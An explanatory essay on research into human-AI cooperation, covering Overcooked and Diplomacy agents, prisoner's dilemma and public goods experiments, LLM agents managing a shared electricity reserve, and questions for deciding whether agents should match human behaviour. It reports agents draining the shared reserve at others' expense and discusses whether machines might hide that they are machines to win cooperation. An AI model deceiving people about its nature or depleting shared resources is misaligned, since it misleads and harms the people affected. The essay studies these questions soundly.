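Agents that learn together can develop habits that nobody else understands. In the cooperative card game Hanabi, some agents came to use the hint "red" or "yellow" to mean that the newest card was playable. *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019) cites this example and explains why such habits do more harm in cooperation than in competition. An agent that expects perfect play from an opponent gains when the opponent makes a mistake. In the paper's illustration, the agent plans for a payoff of 3 and gets 7. If it expects perfect play from a partner, it aims for a joint payoff of 8, but the partner's mistake leaves both with 1.

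The team tested this in a simplified version of the video game Overcooked. Two cooks put three onions in a pot, wait for the soup, put it in a dish and serve it. Each soup earns the pair 20 points. Some of the five kitchens are so cramped that the cooks collide, while others require them to divide up the work.

One kind of agent learned by playing with copies of itself, and another by playing with a small population of agents. The researchers also trained an imitator on about 16 recorded games between people for each kitchen. A "human-aware" agent then practised with the imitator and learned whatever earned the pair the most points.

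In simulations, a second imitator stood in for the human partner. The human-aware agent generally scored highest with it, followed by the first imitator and then the agents trained only with other agents. Sixty people then played with either the human-aware agent or one of the two kinds of agent trained without human data. The human-aware agent did better than both in three kitchens and about as well as the better of them in the other two. In some kitchens, people scored higher with it than with another person.

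This supports having AI systems learn how people behave, but not having them imitate that behaviour. The imitator was the most human-like agent, yet it was a worse partner than the agent that had practised with it. But that comparison comes only from simulation, since the researchers didn't pair the imitator with people.

The human-aware agent's advantage seems to have come from flexibility. In a ring-shaped kitchen, agents trained with copies of themselves usually went round in only one direction, and kept bumping into their human partner until the person gave way. The human-aware agent kept to the shorter path when fetching soup, but tended to adapt to the person's route when carrying onions.

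People also adapted to the agents. In the cramped kitchen, the agents trained without human data always delivered soup by the same path, even if someone was standing in it, and people learned to stay off that path. Carroll and colleagues suspect that this adaptation is why the human-aware agent's lead was smaller with real people than in simulation. People began to learn an unfamiliar partner's habits within a single game, though human-like agents may well be easier to anticipate at first.

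### Practising with varied partners

Carroll and colleagues considered another explanation for their result. An imitator plays erratically, so practising with one exposes an agent to many odd situations, and this variety might help even if the situations don't resemble human play. They thought this unlikely, but an experiment two years later made it more plausible.

In *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*, Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021) trained 32 agents separately, each with copies of itself. They saved three versions of each agent: before training, at half its final score, and after training. A new agent then practised with all 96 saved versions, which no longer learned, so the new agent had to adapt to them.

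In the experiment, 114 people each played 20 one-minute games with a series of agents. They served the most soup with the agent that had practised with varied partners, and they preferred it to the others, including one trained with an imitator of people. Practice with unskilled partners was essential. With a simulated human partner, the agent helped deliver an average of 10.6 dishes per game, compared with 4.7 for a version that had practised only with fully trained partners.

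People also cared about more than the score. They preferred the agent trained with an imitator to the one trained in a population of agents, though they served about as much soup with each.

The best agent resembled people in some ways, although it had never encountered human play. It used the two cooking pots almost equally, as people did, while the other agents strongly favoured one. But it moved around a lot, while people mostly stood still. An agent can therefore pick up a human habit because the habit works, even when resembling people isn't the goal.

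*Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023) went further and trained an agent on deliberately different ways of playing. Of the four agents tested with 25 people in the ring-shaped kitchen, only this agent beat the average score that people achieved with an expert human partner. The margin was barely statistically significant and the comparison covers a single kitchen, but the result shows that a human-like partner isn't always the best one available.

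Practising with varied partners can't teach an agent what its partner wants. Strouse and colleagues acknowledge that their method needs a known score to aim for, and that it could produce poor partners if people approach the task differently. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) gives an example. A person who dislikes onions tries to make tomato soup, but an agent trained by Strouse and colleagues' method doesn't adjust, and they end up with a mixture of onions and tomatoes that scores nothing. The paper proposes including partners with such preferences in training, even when those preferences lower the score. This is a step towards value alignment, because the agent needs to find out that its partner wants tomato soup but doesn't need to dislike onions itself.

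### Predicting rivals in Diplomacy

In the board game Diplomacy, seven players compete for 34 supply centres on a map of Europe, but a player can hardly win without help from others, such as support for an attack. In the "no-press" version, players can't talk, so they have to show their intentions through their moves.

*No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch* (2021) describes DORA, an agent that learned Diplomacy entirely by playing against itself. DORA was superhuman in a two-player version. In the full game, one DORA among six agents built on human data did no better than average, but one agent built on human data did very badly among six DORAs. Each kind of agent did well only among players that shared its conventions, so neither set was better in itself.

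Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, kept their agent's planning close to human play. They began with an imitator trained on human games. During planning, the agent models each player $i$ as trying to maximise

$$u_i(\pi_i, \pi_{-i}) - \lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_i\,\|\,\tau_i),$$

where $u_i$ is the player's expected score, $\pi_i$ is the player's policy, $\pi_{-i}$ is everyone else's, and $\tau_i$ is what the imitator would do. The formula has the same form as the one for post-training in the previous section, with human play in place of the base model. A player with a high $\lambda$ sticks to human habits, and one with a low $\lambda$ goes after points.

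Suppose people choose one move 90% of the time and another 10% of the time, and the rarer move would raise the player's expected score by one percentage point. A player with $\lambda = 0.1$ would choose the rarer move about 11% of the time, and one with $\lambda = 0.0001$ would practically always choose it. The agent, Diplodocus, plans as if the other players' values of $\lambda$ were spread between these two. After the first turn, it uses the lowest $\lambda$ to choose its own moves. It therefore expects others to partly follow human habits, while it tries to score as highly as possible. Human habits still influence its moves to some extent, because it considers only up to 30 likely moves per player, suggested by a network whose training also kept it close to human play.

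The researchers entered four agents in a 200-game tournament with 62 people. Each game had six people and one agent. The people knew an agent was playing but not which player it was.

| Agent | Players it trained with | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Diplodocus, two versions | Players who follow human habits to different degrees | 27% and 26% |
| BRBot | Imitators of people | 23% |
| DORA | Copies of itself | 13% |

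An average player scores one-seventh, or 14.3%. Each agent played only 50 games, so Diplodocus's lead over BRBot could be luck, but the gap between Diplodocus and DORA is much harder to explain by luck. Like the stag hunt example, these results suggest that an agent gains by predicting what people will do and choosing a good reply, even if a person would choose differently.

Scores in a game add up to 100%, so the agent's gain lowered the average score of the people playing against it. Six people playing against an agent that scores 27% average 12.2% each, compared with 14.5% against DORA. Yet when three experts reviewed the games without knowing which agent was which, all of them picked a version of Diplodocus as the agent they would most like to cooperate with.

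### Telling people that they are playing a machine

How people treat a partner also depends on what they think it is. *Behavioural evidence for a transparency–efficiency tradeoff in human–machine cooperation* (Ishowo-Oloko, Bonnefon and colleagues, 2019) separated the effect of this belief from the effect of the partner's behaviour. In the experiment, 698 people played at least 50 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma, about half with another person and the rest with a learning algorithm called S++. S++ rewards cooperation, forgives occasional lapses and punishes prolonged defection. The researchers told about half of each group the truth about their partner and lied to the others.

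People cooperated 46% of the time with the algorithm and 41% with other people. The difference grew during the game because cooperation between people declined, while the algorithm kept people cooperating with it at a steady rate.

But people cooperated about 10 percentage points less when they thought they were playing a machine. The researchers detected no difference in the first round, but one appeared in the second and third, even among people whose partners had made the same moves so far. For most of the game, people who knew that S++ was a machine cooperated less than people who knew that their partner was human. The gap closed only because cooperation between people had fallen so far.

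In this experiment, the researchers told one group of 180 people that they were playing a machine when their partner was human. People cooperated less than when they knew that their partner was a person, even though the partner's behaviour was human. An AI agent that matched human behaviour perfectly and was honest about being a machine would probably also get less cooperation.

To try to solve the problem, the researchers told another 190 people that they were playing a machine and that the data suggested people do better if they treat it like a human. This advice made essentially no difference.

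The label probably cost both sides money. People who cooperated more with S++ also earned more (a correlation of 0.58), though good relations with a partner could account for both. S++'s expected payoff fell during the game, and fell further when people knew what they were playing. As that expectation falls, S++ becomes less likely to try for mutual cooperation, so people's early distrust could make it less cooperative later.

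Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues ask whether people might agree to let machines hide that they are machines, much as orchestras have musicians audition behind a screen. People would have to agree to this as a general policy, because a machine that asked each person for permission to pass as human would reveal that it was a machine. The experiment shows that disclosure can reduce cooperation, but it doesn't show that people would endorse the deception.

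A later experiment found a similar effect with a language model. In *When Trust Collides* (Jiang, Yang and colleagues, 2025), 30 people played 50 rounds with each of three partners, presented as a human, a rule-based program and a language model. All three were GPT-4 Turbo, a 2024 model, instructed to maximise its own score.

| What people thought they were playing | How often they cooperated |
|---|---|
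| A human | 54.0% |
| A rule-based program | 47.5% |
| A language model | 47.7% |

People also took longer to decide when they thought their partner was human. Overall, the kind of machine made almost no difference to cooperation. The participants were a small sample of young adults who already used language models. They could see the experimenter who was supposedly making the human partner's choices, which might have made them more cooperative than with an anonymous person.

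### Distrust or exploitation?

People might defect against a machine because they expect it to defect, or because they expect it to cooperate and don't mind taking advantage of it. The difference matters to developers because a record of cooperation might reduce distrust over time, but it also makes an agent more attractive to people who want to exploit it.

Researchers call the second motive algorithm exploitation, and usually cite studies such as Karpus and colleagues (2021) for it. *Generative Agent-Based Models for Complex Systems Research* (Lu, Aleta and colleagues, 2024) reviews earlier work and reports that people were more likely to exploit an AI agent than another person, and felt less guilty about it. But *Human cooperation with artificial agents varies across countries* found that this isn't true everywhere. A company that tested its negotiating agent in one country could therefore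 misjudge how people would treat it in another.

The payoffs used by Jiang and colleagues show who gains from exploitation. Each player gets 3 if both cooperate, and a lone defector gets 5 while the cooperator gets nothing. Suppose an agent always cooperates, and people cooperate with it at the rates in the table:

| What people think the agent is | Agent earns per round | Person earns per round |
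|---|---|---|
| A human | 1.62 | 3.92 |
| A language model | 1.43 | 4.05 |

A person gains 0.13 points per round by cooperating less with a partner they know is a language model, and the model loses 0.19. Someone else usually bears that loss, since the model may be acting for another person. Anyone measuring only how well the model's partners do would count exploitation as a success.

Conditional cooperation limits this loss for an agent's owner, as it does for people, and S++ does something close to it. The habit makes exploitation less profitable, so it would be worth having even if people did not share it.

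### One machine in a group

In a larger group, people may not be able to tell what the machine is doing. *Bounded Normative Equivalence in Human–AI Cooperation* (Mutzner, Yasseri and Rauhut, 2026) studied groups of three people and a bot in a public goods game. Each player got 100 tokens a round, and the researchers multiplied the contributions by 1.5 before dividing them equally among the four. They told some groups that the fourth player was human and others that it was an AI. The bot always gave everything, always gave nothing, or matched the group's previous average. Players saw only the total contribution.

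The label made little difference to the 236 people in the final sample. They gave roughly 40 to 50 tokens at first and 30 to 40 by the tenth round, whether they thought the fourth player was a person or an AI. Mutzner and colleagues conclude that any effect of the label was smaller than 5 tokens. The true uncertainty is probably larger than they calculate, because their model doesn't account for members of the same group influencing one another, and there were only about 80 groups.

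More surprisingly, the bot's strategy had no clear effect either. The main statistical test can't settle this, because it adjusts for what the others gave in the previous round, which is presumably the main way a generous bot would influence people. But average contributions were also similar with all three bots. One player's generosity may be hard to notice in a total that includes two other people's contributions.

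The bot's strategy did matter for what everyone earned. If each person gives 40 tokens whatever the bot does, the earnings per round are as follows:

| What the bot does | Bot earns | Each person earns | Group total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives nothing | 145 | 105 | 460 |
| Gives 40, as people do | 120 | 120 | 480 |
| Gives 100 | 82.5 | 142.5 | 510 |

A generous bot benefits the people in its group and raises total earnings, but it earns less than a bot that matches what they give. That may be worthwhile for a public body that wants the group to prosper, but a private user who owns the bot is in effect giving money to three strangers, who don't know about it and give no more in return.

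Participants also rated how socially appropriate different contributions were. They rated giving nothing very low, and ratings rose with the amount up to 75 tokens, but 100 tokens rated no higher than 75. The contributions they considered most appropriate were therefore well above what they contributed themselves. Ratings were much the same whether or not the group supposedly included an AI. A bot that followed these ratings would give at least 75 tokens, instead of the 40 or so it would give if it matched people's actual contributions.

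People may have treated humans and AI similarly because there were few machines and a lack of information about individuals. Mutzner and colleagues contrast their result with a 2025 study by Makovi and colleagues, in which people who believed that all their partners were machines cooperated less than people do with each other. The option to punish raised cooperation but didn't close the gap, while combining punishments with rewards closed it.

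### How people treat each other afterwards

A habit of exploiting or cooperating with machines could carry over to people. After the public goods game, Mutzner and colleagues had each participant play a single prisoner's dilemma with another member of their group. About half the participants cooperated when all the members were supposedly human. The rate was similar in groups with a supposed AI, though it reached about two-thirds when the AI matched the others' contributions. None of the differences was statistically significant, so there is no sign that a short game with an AI made people less cooperative. Ruling out gradual effects would take a longer study.

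Participants also predicted what their partner would do, which helps show why some defected. Nearly half expected cooperation and cooperated, about a quarter expected defection and defected, and only 10% to 20% expected cooperation and defected anyway. Most defectors were therefore more like the pessimistic Ben from an earlier section than the selfish one, although people who defect have a reason to claim they expected their partner to do the same.

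If a machine improves how people behave, the improvement may not last once the machine is gone. *Human cooperation with artificial agents varies across countries* cites experiments in which adding a bot to a group improved cooperation and coordination. But *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission* found that a better solution introduced by an algorithm could quickly disappear as people copied one another if it went against their biases. Repeated contact with the algorithm could prevent this. The experiment was about solving problems, and a habit of cooperating might last longer if people can see that they benefit from it. Still, cooperation between people declined even during the 50 rounds of Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues' game, and S++ had to keep rewarding and punishing its partners to keep their cooperation steady.

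## What to find out before matching agents to people in a given domain

Findings from kitchens, card games and laboratory dilemmas give only rough guidance to a developer whose agents will do something else, such as managing household electricity. Six questions can help the developer decide whether those agents should behave as people do. Their order matters because each answer affects what to measure next.

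### A shared reserve that runs dry

Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026), in *Draining the Energy Commons*, had copies of a language model manage four households with a shared electricity reserve. Each household has 7.25 kWh to spare by day and needs 10 kWh at night, of which it can switch off 3. If it stores its whole surplus in its own battery, it is usually 2.75 kWh short at night, so the four households together need 11 kWh from the reserve. The reserve starts at 30 kWh and can hold $K = 60$. When it contains $S$ kWh, a renewable source adds

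$$rS\left(1 - \frac{S}{K}\right)$$

the next day. The gain is largest when the reserve is half full and falls to zero when it is empty. In the harshest condition $r$ is 0.611, so a half-full reserve gains 9.17 kWh a day, while one with 10 kWh left gains only 5.1. Heavy use also gradually reduces the reserve's capacity.

Each agent's instructions were to keep its own household supplied for as long as the run lasted. They included a warning that drawing the reserve down heavily would lower its capacity for everyone, but no request to preserve it or to cooperate. The agents couldn't communicate or see what the others had taken, and they didn't know that a run would last 24 rounds. Each model played ten runs in each condition. The table shows how far below half full the reserve was at the end of the night, on average, counting nights when it was at least half full as zero.

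| Highest possible daily gain | GPT-5.4 Mini | Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | Grok 4.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13.75 kWh | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 11.00 kWh | 0% | 0.5% | 0% |
| 10.00 kWh | 13.2% | 24.1% | 35.5% |
| 9.17 kWh | 39.4% | 45.5% | 57.6% |

The reserve lasted when its daily gain could cover the 11 kWh the households needed. In the harshest condition, it practically ran out in 29 of 30 runs. The households then had to switch things off or buy expensive electricity from the grid.

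They could have avoided most of this. If each household switches off 0.46 kWh a night, the four of them use only the 9.17 kWh that a half-full reserve regains, and over 24 nights they go without about 44 kWh between them. Suppose they instead switch nothing off and request whatever they are missing. The reserve then runs out around the fourteenth night, and they are about 110 kWh short over the ten nights that remain. (These totals ignore the gradual loss of capacity.)

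### 1. Is the agent a stand-in, a partner, a delegate or a decision-maker?

An agent could have any of four roles in this building:

- A stand-in predicts how residents would use the reserve, for example before the electricity company changes its prices.
- A partner works alongside the residents without representing any of them. It might run the building's heat pump and draw on the same reserve.
- A delegate manages one household's electricity on its behalf.
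- A decision-maker sets limits that every household must keep to.

To find out an agent's actual role, someone should follow a sample of its outputs and see what they change. If a company automatically turns a stand-in's forecasts into limits on each household, the stand-in has become a decision-maker. The agents in the electricity study were closest to delegates, since each looked after one household.

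The developer already has a good case for matching agents to people if the outputs only inform people who check them against real data. But if the outputs move electricity, the developer needs answers to the other questions first.

### 2. How do the people concerned behave, and how much do they differ?

The electricity study had no human participants, so we don't know whether people would have drained the reserve too. Published comparisons of models and people may not answer such questions. Teo found that readers can rarely work out from them how large the difference is, and that there were none for some kinds of contest, such as auctions in which losing bidders also pay.

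Because populations vary, the best study would give the same task to residents of the buildings where the agents will work. It should record how much each household draws at different reserve levels, how it reacts when the reserve falls unexpectedly, and whether its habits change with practice.

Averages can be badly misleading here. Suppose that in the harshest condition half of all households switch off 1.2 kWh every night and the other half switch off nothing. The average is 0.6 kWh, so four agents that each copy it save 2.4 kWh, more than the 1.83 kWh a group needs to maintain its reserve. But a real group of four needs at least two of the thriftier households to save enough. If groups form at random, 31% of them have fewer than two, and their reserve runs down. A company that tested its plans on four average agents would miss these failures.

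If most groups of residents already keep the reserve at least half full, agents that match them lose little. If most groups drain it, matching may still be right for a stand-in, but a developer of delegates has to find out what the residents think of the result.

### 3. Which standard applies, and who sets it?

Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues calculated two standards for the reserve, counting a kWh bought from the grid as twice as bad as a kWh switched off. They looked for the group optimum, which is the single policy that would serve all four households best, and for an approximate equilibrium, in which each household considers only itself.

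Whether self-interested households preserve the reserve in equilibrium depends on how patient they are. If each night counts 95% as much as the night before, a night two weeks away counts about half as much as tonight, and even self-interested households keep the reserve at least half full. At 90%, that night counts less than a quarter as much, and self-interested households drain the reserve, even though preserving it is still best for the group. A developer therefore needs to know how much residents care about the next fortnight before concluding that self-interest is the problem. The calculations considered only policies that stay the same every night, so households that vary their policies might do better.

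Neither calculation shows what residents endorse. *Do people expect different behavior from large language models* used a method that could help. Its 2,658 British and American participants rated how appropriate various choices were, and earned a bonus if they gave the most common rating. The bonus gives people a reason to report a shared norm instead of the answer that makes them look good. In the dictator game, participants rated offers as less appropriate when a language model made them on someone's behalf than when a person did.

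Residents could rate every possible draw in this way, once for a neighbour and once for a neighbour's agent. If they rate the amount people actually draw as the most appropriate, that supports matching. If they prefer a smaller draw, an agent that copies people will break its neighbours' norms. It may also cause offence if residents hold agents to a stricter standard than they hold each other. However, the method measures what residents believe others approve of, and they could all be wrong about that.

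Someone must also decide whose ratings count. The four households can agree on how to share their reserve, but their purchases from the grid may affect other people. Researchers often leave such matters open. *Structuring the Space of Sociotechnical Alignment* (Dönmez and Falenska, 2026) reviewed 281 papers on making language technology behave in socially desirable ways. Many didn't specify which values or norms they meant, or whose. When annotators labelled each paper by the behaviour it aimed for, the most common label was "underspecified".

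### What people recommend

In *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs*, Google researchers Taubenfeld, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) gave 25 language models 2,262 everyday dilemmas, each with two possible actions. For each dilemma, ten people also chose the action they preferred. These people came from a pool of 550, according to a summary by Taubenfeld, Gekhman and Nezry (2026). In one dilemma, a manager is as frightened of layoffs as the team is. Nine of the ten people advised hiding the fear, but Claude Sonnet 4 advised admitting it.

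When all ten people agreed, the larger models nearly always sided with them. When only eight agreed, the models sided with the majority a little over 80% of the time. When people were evenly split, a typical model still gave the same recommendation more than 90% of the time, and ten different models mostly agreed. If millions of people ask models for advice, this consistency could push them all in one direction.

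People in the study said what one should do, but none of them had to face a frightened team. A resident might advise a neighbour not to run the tumble dryer during a shortage and then run their own. The results are therefore some evidence of what people endorse but very little evidence of what they do. Ten people are also a small sample. If the population were evenly split on a dilemma, eight or more of the ten would still agree about 11% of the time, so some of the models' apparent departures from consensus may be due to chance.

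Taubenfeld and colleagues call their comparison a diagnostic tool and don't argue that an assistant should give advice in the same proportions as people do. They also found that models' self-descriptions were poor predictors of their recommendations. All 25 models rated themselves as fairly unimpulsive, but most recommended the impulsive action more than half the time when people were divided. Finding out whether an agent would preserve the reserve therefore requires observing what it does, not just asking it.

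### 4. Does the gap come from mistakes, preferences or circumstances?

Suppose residents say everyone should cut their electricity use by 0.46 kWh, but they don't do it themselves. Their behaviour alone can't show what they want, so an experimenter has to change their situation and see how they respond.

| Change | Obstacle it removes | Likely explanation if residents then draw less |
|---|---|---|
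| Show how each choice will affect the reserve | Missing information | They misunderstood how the reserve refills |
| Give them more time and a practice run | Haste | They hadn't worked out the consequences |
| Let them talk to each other | Uncertainty about others' plans | They didn't expect their neighbours to save |
| Offer a contract that binds each household only if all four sign | The risk of saving alone | They feared that others would take advantage |

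If residents understand the consequences, have time to think and still refuse the contract, they probably prefer to use the electricity now. That preference is a reason for a delegate to refuse too, within whatever limits the neighbours are entitled to set. If they refuse by mistake, the delegate has a reason not to match them, because the household would want its agent to avoid the mistake. The delegate also has a reason not to match behaviour caused by circumstances it can escape. For example, four delegates might be able to exchange binding promises in a second, and then they would have no reason to copy the caution of people who can't. A stand-in should match the residents' behaviour whatever its cause.

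The experimenter should test the changes in combination, which takes 16 versions if each of the four is either present or absent. For example, the forecast alone and the contract alone might each reduce draws by 0.1 kWh per household, while both together reduce them by 0.5. That would mean residents needed to know both how much to save and that others would save it too. Even this design leaves some doubt, since residents might save because others shamed them in conversation or because they took the forecast as an instruction. Private interviews some weeks later would help show whether residents still approve of what they did.

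The same changes can reveal why an agent fails. When the researchers let the models reason more in the harshest condition, Gemini's average shortfall fell from 45.5% to 10.2%, but GPT's and Grok's didn't improve. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues compare the groups to impatient optimisers, but accept that poor planning, partial understanding or failed coordination could all produce the same behaviour.

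An even simpler explanation for Grok's results is that its agents may not have been weighing the future at all. If every household stores its surplus, switches nothing off while the reserve lasts and requests what it is missing, the average shortfall is about 58% and the reserve runs out around night 14. Grok's figures were 57.6% and night 14.3.

### Trying the changes on simulated residents

Experiments with residents are slow, so a researcher may want to try the changes on simulated residents first. These trials can mislead if the model has less information about the experiment than the researcher does. In *The Challenge of Using LLMs to Simulate Human Behavior*, Gui and Toubia (2023) asked GPT-4o Mini, a 2024 model, whether a shopper would buy each of 40 products at prices from zero to twice the usual. About 1,000 people answered similar questions. The people were less likely to buy as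 prices rose, but the simulated shoppers were most likely to buy at prices in the middle of the range.

Gui and Toubia argue that the model was filling in missing context. Each prompt gave one price but left out that the researchers had set it at random. When they asked the model to supply other details, a higher price in the prompt led to higher prices for competing products and for the shopper's last purchase. These links make sense in real shops, but they mean the experiment varies several things at once. Similarly, a model told that the reserve is refilling slowly might add a drought and worried neighbours. Its simulated residents would then respond to more than the scarcity.

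Adding details to the prompt is only a partial remedy. When the researchers fixed the price of a rival drink, simulated customers bought Coca-Cola if and only if it cost no more than the rival. Real shoppers pay less attention to such comparisons. Telling the model how the experiment worked, including the range of random prices, reduced errors in every model tested, but for GPT-4o Mini the average error in the probability of buying fell only from 0.53 to 0.40. Training on human answers for other kinds of product reduced it to 0.13, and doing both reduced it to 0.11. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-based Human Simulations Have Not Yet Been Reliable*, blame unreliable results on both the models and the design of simulations.

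Lin, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Intervention*, suggest checking simulated people by asking them about something the experiment couldn't have changed. How slowly the reserve refills shouldn't affect whether residents have children, so if, say, 30% have children in one condition and 50% in the other, the researcher is comparing different populations. Lin and colleagues found such differences in most of the models they tested. Adding general facts such as income and education sometimes made the differences larger, while adding details closely related to the topic often made them smaller. For electricity, these details might include the type of heating and whether anyone works from home. Passing the check is only weak evidence that the populations match, because they may differ in ways that nobody asked about.

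### 5. What happens in mixed groups and over time?

Every group in the electricity study consisted of four copies of one model. In a real building, an agent may act for one flat while people in the others make their own choices. To study mixed groups like this, researchers could take many groups of four households and randomly give agents to none, some or all of the households in each. They should compare agents that copy residents with agents that predict what residents will do and try to preserve the reserve.

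In the harshest condition, if a careful delegate's three neighbours each draw 2.75 kWh a night, they take 8.25 of the 9.17 kWh that the reserve can regain. The delegate can still keep the reserve half full, but only by cutting its household's use by 1.83 kWh a night, four times the household's fair share of the reduction. If the delegate copies the neighbours instead, its household avoids this cut at first, but then the reserve runs out. The researchers therefore need to measure each household's losses as well as the state of the reserve, and check whether neighbours save more or less when the agent saves.

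The case for matching would be stronger if residents cooperated more with human-like agents and kept doing so, and weaker if they soon learned to work with an agent that behaved differently and left everyone better off.

A short trial could give the wrong answer. In the harshest condition of the electricity study, at least 93% of the purchases from the grid came in the second half of the run. A trial that stopped after 12 nights would have made heavy use look almost free. Researchers should also keep measuring after they remove the agents, to find out whether residents picked up any habits from them.

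### 6. Does the match survive new prompts, stakes and partners?

Small changes in an app could undo a match that took months to achieve. In *Prompt framing governs LLM default following in collective-action settings* (Montero-Porras, Abels and Lenaerts, 2026), seven language models chose how many tokens to take from a resource shared by four players. If the group takes $X$ tokens in total, each token is worth $2.3 - 0.025X$. The group earns the most when each player takes 11.5 tokens and earns about 13.2. In equilibrium, each takes 18.4 and earns about 8.5. If each takes 23, the tokens are worth nothing.

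The researchers then filled in a value in advance and told the model that it could choose another. On average, this made the models more likely to choose the value they saw, even when it was 26, which makes no sense by any standard. The effect depended heavily on wording, and the same model could follow the value with one wording and ignore it with another. The models made single choices without written reasoning, so an agent that reasons first might be more consistent. People also follow such defaults, though in an earlier experiment the effect faded over repeated rounds after the default was removed. An app that fills in a request for 2.75 kWh might therefore influence residents for a week and their agents for much longer.

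To test a match, a developer should decide in advance how large an error is acceptable, then change the situation for both people and agents, for example by changing the wording, making grid electricity much more expensive, or giving them different neighbours. What agents are told about their partners also matters. Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues told their models that their neighbours were human, when they were other copies of the model. A match achieved this way might disappear if the agents were told the truth.

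The electricity study tried only one prompt, but it included a version with a faster refill and higher demand, in which all three models drained the reserve even further. Developers should also test the complete system they plan to install. As Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2025) argue in *AI Agent Behavioral Science*, an agent's behaviour depends on its memory, tools and surroundings as well as the underlying model.

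If the match holds after these changes, that is evidence that the agent has learned how residents respond. If it holds only for the original wording, the developer has tuned a prompt and should not rely on the match elsewhere.

### How the role changes the answer

The same findings can support matching in one role and count against it in another.

| Role | Most important thing to find out | Should its choices match people's? |
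|---|---|---|
| Stand-in | Whether it predicts residents in new conditions | Yes, including their mistakes and differences |
| Partner | How residents respond to it over time | Only where this helps them to work together |
| Delegate | Why its household acts as it does | Only where the household, once informed, stands by its choices and the neighbours' limits allow them |
| Decision-maker | Which standard residents accept, and who may set it | No, but it must predict how they will respond |

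One product can combine several roles. A delegate might consult stand-ins for the neighbours to estimate how much electricity will be left tomorrow. If the man upstairs runs his tumble dryer every night, his stand-in should do the same, but that doesn't mean the delegate should.
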